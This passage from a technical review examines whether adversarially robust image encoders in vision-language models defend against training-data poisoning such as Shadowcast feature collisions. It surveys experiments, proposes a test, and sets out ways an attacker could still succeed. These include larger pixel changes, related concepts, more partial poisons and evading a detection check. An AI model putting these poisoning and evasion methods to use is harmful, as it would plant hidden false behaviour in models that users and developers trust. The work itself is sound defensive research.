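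Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weaker results to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's original features. AdvXLCLIP-L didn't have this requirement, but it also trained on far more data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the requirement's effect. ViT-B/16 didn't have to match CLIP either, and it did worse than FARE, although it is a smaller encoder. The scale and kind of training data may therefore matter more than whether an encoder has to stay close to CLIP's features.

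### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

On unaltered pictures, LLaVA lost about 13 points on captions and 6 percentage points of accuracy with FARE, and about 4 and 3 with AdvXLCLIP-L. On questions about text in pictures, accuracy fell from 42.9% with ordinary CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, perhaps because reading depends on fine detail. But on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, FARE did as well as ordinary CLIP.

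Robust encoders also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object was in the picture. On POPE, which tests this ability, LLaVA scored 86.4 out of 100 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

Older methods lowered scores on clean images more. In the original tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA's average clean score across two captioning and two question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE and to 55.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, FARE and TeCoA scored nearly the same, at 26.3 and 24.0.

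### Attacks with a chosen result

Most of these attacks are meant only to make the answer wrong, whereas feature collision aims for a particular concept. Targeted attacks, which are meant to make the model produce a chosen sentence, are a closer comparison. Schlarmann and colleagues tested six target sentences, including "Sell your stocks", on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 search steps. At 4/255, the attacks always succeeded against ordinary CLIP and never against the FARE encoder trained at that limit. Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks at 8/255 mostly succeeded against FARE, but AdvXLCLIP-L resisted them. The filter test by Croce and colleagues is closer still to feature collision because it moved pictures' features towards those of harmless pictures. Robust encoders lost much less accuracy in that test than ordinary CLIP did.

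Malik and colleagues also measured how much an attack changed a picture's features after the connector. The average cosine similarity between the features before and after the attack was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 in the most robust model. For vectors of equal length, these figures correspond to movements of 97% and 32% of that length. The attack was designed to make the model answer wrongly, so one designed to change the features might move them farther.

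### Other designs and later changes to the encoder

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping features stable is not enough against attacks on the link between pictures and text. Its method combines a feature loss like FARE's with one that keeps an altered picture close to its full caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. In one example, with changes of up to 2/255, LLaVA described a construction crane as a giraffe with either TeCoA or FARE but recognised the crane with the combined method.

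Training takes less compute if the encoder stays frozen. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with encoders that also handle sound, video and other inputs. They trained only a small network placed after the frozen encoder, with less than 1% of the parameters, and raised robustness by up to 47.3% against perturbations of up to 4/255. However, such a network cannot undo an exact feature collision, because it receives the same features for both images.

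Adversarial training of the whole VLM also failed when Malik and colleagues started from ordinary CLIP. The caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was zero. When they let the already robust AdvXLCLIP-L change during adversarial instruction tuning, the caption score under that attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. A developer who adopts a robust encoder therefore has a reason to freeze it, although freezing also lets an attacker calculate its features in advance.

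Mei and colleagues report that images altered to fool a robust encoder also fool other VLMs more often than images altered to fool an ordinary one. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a developer uses might therefore do better using a published robust encoder as a substitute. However, their attack pushes an image's features away from their original values, and they did not test whether feature collisions also transfer better.

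## Whether robust encoders stop poisoned training images

A robust encoder limits how far an attacker can move an image's features, so it should weaken a feature collision. It is still unclear whether this is enough to stop the poisoning. Xu and colleagues did not study defences, but they name adversarial training as one that could be adapted from image classifiers, and expect problems with loss functions, the amount of computing needed and the model's performance. *DPOison-VL* tested only defences that process or filter the training images. Malik and colleagues put robust encoders into LLaVA, but tested them against altered images that users give the finished model. None of the three trained a VLM with a robust encoder on feature-collision poisons.

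The defences in *DPOison-VL* gave uneven protection. After the poisoned images were randomly resized or cropped, the politician attack still succeeded about 90% of the time with 3% poisons, and the traffic-light attack succeeded about as often with 4%. JPEG compression kept the success rate low for the red-car task but not for the other two. Three filters looked for outliers among the images' CLIP features. When the best filter flagged 10% of the images, it caught 8.5% or 12.9% of the poisons, depending on the version of CLIP, compared with 10% for random selection. These poisons were made by gradient matching on Qwen3-VL, so there was no particular reason for them to stand out in CLIP's features.

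### The missing experiment

A direct test could reuse Shadowcast's model, clean data, four tasks and test photographs, with up to 200 poisons per task. Researchers would fine-tune the model with ordinary CLIP, with FARE and with AdvXLCLIP-L, keeping the encoder frozen each time. AdvXLCLIP-L would first need a connector and language model trained to work with it. For each encoder, they would compare four kinds of added training examples:

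| Added examples | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Unaltered salads with their captions | how often the model makes the error without an attack |
| Poisons made against ordinary CLIP | whether changing the encoder defeats existing poisons |
| Poisons remade against the robust encoder | whether the defence holds when the attacker knows about it |
| Unaltered hamburgers with the salads' captions | roughly what an exact collision could achieve |

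The unaltered salads are needed because even a clean LLaVA-1.5 described video games as healthy in half the test pictures, and a robust encoder may change that rate. The falsely captioned hamburgers are needed because a low success rate for the remade poisons has two possible causes. If the hamburgers succeed 95% of the time and the remade poisons 10%, the encoder has blocked the collision. If both succeed 10% of the time, the model has learned little from any of the captions, and the experiment can't show whether the encoder blocked the collision.

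Pixel limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 would cover changes smaller and larger than those used to train the encoders. The researchers should also report how close the patch vectors came to their targets, compared with the usual distance between two different pictures. Remaking 200 poisons for each task and limit would require 3,200 images per encoder, or about 76 hours on one graphics card at the 86 seconds per image that Xu and colleagues needed. A fair test would take longer because it needs repeated searches from different starting points to rule out a weak attack.

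Until someone runs this experiment, the closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Most of it dates from 2021 to 2023 and uses small pictures.

### Classifier attacks on one target

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested defences against several attacks, including feature collision. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered 1% of the training images by up to 16/255 using Bullseye Polytope, which centres a group of poisons on the target.

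They compared ordinary adversarial training with a method of their own, which they call poison immunity. It splits each training batch at random into pretend poisons and pretend targets. A short attack alters the pretend poisons so that training on them would make the network mislabel the targets. The network then trains on both groups with their correct labels. With three quarters of each batch as pretend poisons, the method gave these results:

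| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial training at 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Poison immunity throughout | 10% | 88.6% |
| Poison immunity, then ordinary retraining of the last layer | 20% | 88.7% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% is a single success. The fall from 100% is clear, but the differences between 5%, 10% and 20% are uncertain. Poison immunity also cut the success rate of the original *Poison Frogs* attack from 100% to 15%, even though the attacker knew the defended network exactly.

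The last row is closest to fine-tuning a VLM with a frozen robust encoder, because it combines robust features with ordinary training on the poisons. Most of the protection came from the features alone. However, this network had been trained against simulated poisoning, whereas FARE trains against changes to single images.

Plots of the features show that the poisons no longer gathered around the target, so the collision had mostly failed. The network also classified the poisons that did come close to the target as the target's class, despite their training labels. A VLM may not benefit from this second effect. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has only 512 weights per category and has to fit 50,000 pictures, so it cannot easily make an exception for a few poisons. A language model with billions of weights has much more capacity to learn an odd caption.

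Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, found that an attacker who prepares for adversarial training can do far better. They changed gradient matching in two ways: they calculated the gradients on an adversarially trained network, and they favoured poisons that already had a high loss, because adversarial training would then change them less. The developer trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, with adversarial changes of up to 2/255. Poisons made up 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 0.5% of the Tiny ImageNet set, with changes of up to 16/255:

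| Training set | Poisons made on an ordinary network | Poisons made on a robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 62.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 32.5% | 97.5% |

The CIFAR-10 networks would have appeared completely safe if tested only with the old poisons, so the missing VLM experiment has to include remade poisons.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who could change pixels by up to eight times as much as the developer could. At a limit of 8/255, the attack did not always work on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, it never made a VGG-11 mislabel the unaltered target when the poisons had been made with a different architecture. Longer training also helped the attack. One set of poisons failed in every run after 40 passes through the data, succeeded in 62.5% of runs after 60, and succeeded in all of them after 80. By then the network had begun to overfit, and its accuracy on altered test pictures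 was falling. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on each Shadowcast poison only once, so this weakness may matter less there.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

Much of the research on adversarial training as a poisoning defence concerns a different aim. The attacker alters many or all of the training pictures to make the classifier worse in general, as in the experiments by Fowl and colleagues. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove a guarantee for this case. With x for an original picture, x′ for its altered version and y for its correct label,

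E[ L(θ; x, y) ] ≤ E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x′ + δ, y) ]

The left side is the ordinary loss on the original pictures, and the right side is the worst-case loss that adversarial training reduces on the altered ones. If the attacker changed no pixel value by more than ε, the original is one of the permitted versions of the altered picture, so its loss can't exceed the worst case. If the attacker used 8/255 and the developer trains with 4/255, the original may lie outside the permitted range, and the guarantee no longer applies.

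Tao and colleagues also analyse a model with one robust feature and many weak, non-robust ones. The robust feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while each weak feature averages only 0.01 and −0.01. All features have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker reverses the weak features in the training data. With 30,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data is right on about 98% of clean images, but one fitted to the altered data is right on only 16%. Adversarial training makes the classifier stop using the weak features, which raises its accuracy to 84%. It remains below 98% because the weak features are useful for classifying clean images.

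In their experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and part of ImageNet, adversarial training restored much of the lost accuracy. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) likewise found that such poisons gradually stopped working as adversarial training used larger changes. Fowl and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training improved accuracy on their poisoned data but not to the level of clean training. They also point out that, even without poisoning, it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%.

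The guarantee by Tao and colleagues limits a model's average error, so it provides little assurance against Shadowcast. If hamburgers appear in 0.1% of all pictures, a model that gets every hamburger wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If the guarantee is applied to the poisoned images alone, it protects the model's descriptions of the original salad images, which the attacker never wanted to change.

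Adversarial training does not always protect even overall accuracy when the developer trains against pixel changes as large as the attacker's. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with both limits set to 8/255. Accuracy fell by 13.31 percentage points, about seven times as much as with earlier attacks and as much as if the developer had discarded 83% of the training data.

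Their method makes pictures of different classes share features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains that one version pushes each picture's features away from the centre of its own class, and another pulls them towards the centre of the nearest other class. The inequality still holds, but it guarantees a low loss on ordinary pictures only if training can make the adversarial loss low, which becomes difficult when the classes overlap.

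Wen and colleagues refute the belief that a developer is safe whenever the pixel limit used in training matches the attacker's. But their attack made the data less useful for training, which is easier than teaching a network one particular false answer. Their result is a reason to test robust encoders at the attacker's full pixel limit, but it is only weak evidence that a feature collision would succeed there.

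### What an attacker could still do

An attacker facing a frozen robust encoder has three options left. The distance bound from the discussion of adversarial training helps with two of them. Under this bound, a poison's features stay at least D − r from its target's, where D is the distance between the features of the unaltered base and target images, and r is the farthest a permitted change can move the base image's features.

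One option for an attacker is to change the pixels more. The bound covers this only if r is known for the larger limit, and r may be so large there that the bound rules nothing out. FARE's resistance to targeted attacks on finished models also fell sharply when the limit rose from 4/255 to 8/255.

A larger change is also easier for reviewers to see, and its pattern may be more recognisable. Zhang and colleagues found traces of meaningful shapes in perturbations made against a robust network, while those made against an ordinary one looked more like random noise.

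An attacker can also choose concepts that lie close together, which lowers D and the bound by the same amount. Geiping and colleagues note that poisoning attacks generally work better between related classes, and the Shadowcast tasks already use related concepts.

A robust encoder would therefore probably protect a model better against mistaking a hamburger for a bicycle than against confusing two dashboard lights, although the second error may be more useful to an attacker. In the extreme case, an attacker doesn't need to change any pixels. Truthful captions about healthy veggie burgers might slightly shift a model's descriptions of hamburgers, and an encoder's robustness to pixel changes can't prevent that.

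The attacker's remaining option, which the bound does not cover, is to accept an incomplete match and use more poisons. In the earlier two-feature model, a salad moved 30% of the way towards a hamburger had about 15% of the effect of an exact collision. If these effects simply added up, about 330 such poisons would have the same effect as 50 exact ones, and one graphics card could make them in eight hours. In practice they would not simply add up, because each caption would also strengthen the correct association with salads. Even so, a developer can't assume that halving the quality of the match makes the attack harmless.

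Gradient matching does not aim for a match in features at all. A frozen robust encoder still restricts it, since the image affects the language model's gradient only through its features. If K is again the fastest rate at which that gradient changes with the features, then

‖g(x_p) − g(x_b)‖ ≤ K r

so the poison's gradient has to stay within K r of the unaltered base image's gradient. A smaller r leaves the attacker less room. But nobody has measured K for a VLM, and if it is large, small differences in features may be enough. The high success rates of *DPOison-VL* make this attack at least as important to test with a robust encoder as feature collision.

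### Choosing an encoder before training or after

It matters when a developer installs the robust encoder, because a poisoned model errs even on unaltered pictures. If the encoder is installed before fine-tuning, the altered salad image should keep features close to those of an ordinary salad, so the model should learn a correct association from its caption. An attacker who made the poisoned images against ordinary CLIP would have to submit new ones adapted to the robust encoder.

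Installing FARE after fine-tuning on the poisons would do almost nothing to stop the attack. By then the language model or the connector has learned to describe hamburger features as healthy food. FARE keeps the features of unaltered pictures close to CLIP's, so an ordinary hamburger photo would still produce roughly the features that trigger the false description.

Adversarial training of the finished model is not a reliable repair either. It teaches the model to give the same answer when someone alters an image, and that answer may be false. It can also harm the model, as it did when Malik and colleagues applied it to an unpoisoned LLaVA with ordinary CLIP.

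A real repair has to change what the model learned. The developer could remove the poisons and repeat the fine-tuning from a copy saved beforehand, or train further on hamburgers with correct descriptions. Both require knowing which data to trust. Geiping and colleagues similarly note that repairing a classifier by removing some neurons and retraining the network works only with plenty of trustworthy clean data. Developers also have to notice the problem first, and ordinary tests that would reveal a fall in overall accuracy usually don't reveal an error about one target.

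The encoder's own training data needs protection as well. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poisons that make adversarial training ineffective, so a developer who downloads an adversarially trained encoder should test its robustness instead of assuming the training worked.

After an attack, a robust encoder could still help to find the poisons, because its features can be compared with CLIP's. FARE and CLIP give similar features for an unaltered picture. For a salad picture poisoned against CLIP, CLIP's features should lie near a hamburger's and FARE's near a salad's. Schlarmann and colleagues found that the two encoders' summary vectors typically differed by about 7 units on unaltered pictures. For pictures altered to move CLIP's features as far as possible, a difference of at least 21 can be inferred from their figures. A collision may move the features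 less than that, and nobody has tried this check on Shadowcast poisons. An attacker could try to evade it by searching for a collision in both encoders at once, but this would require overcoming FARE's robustness.
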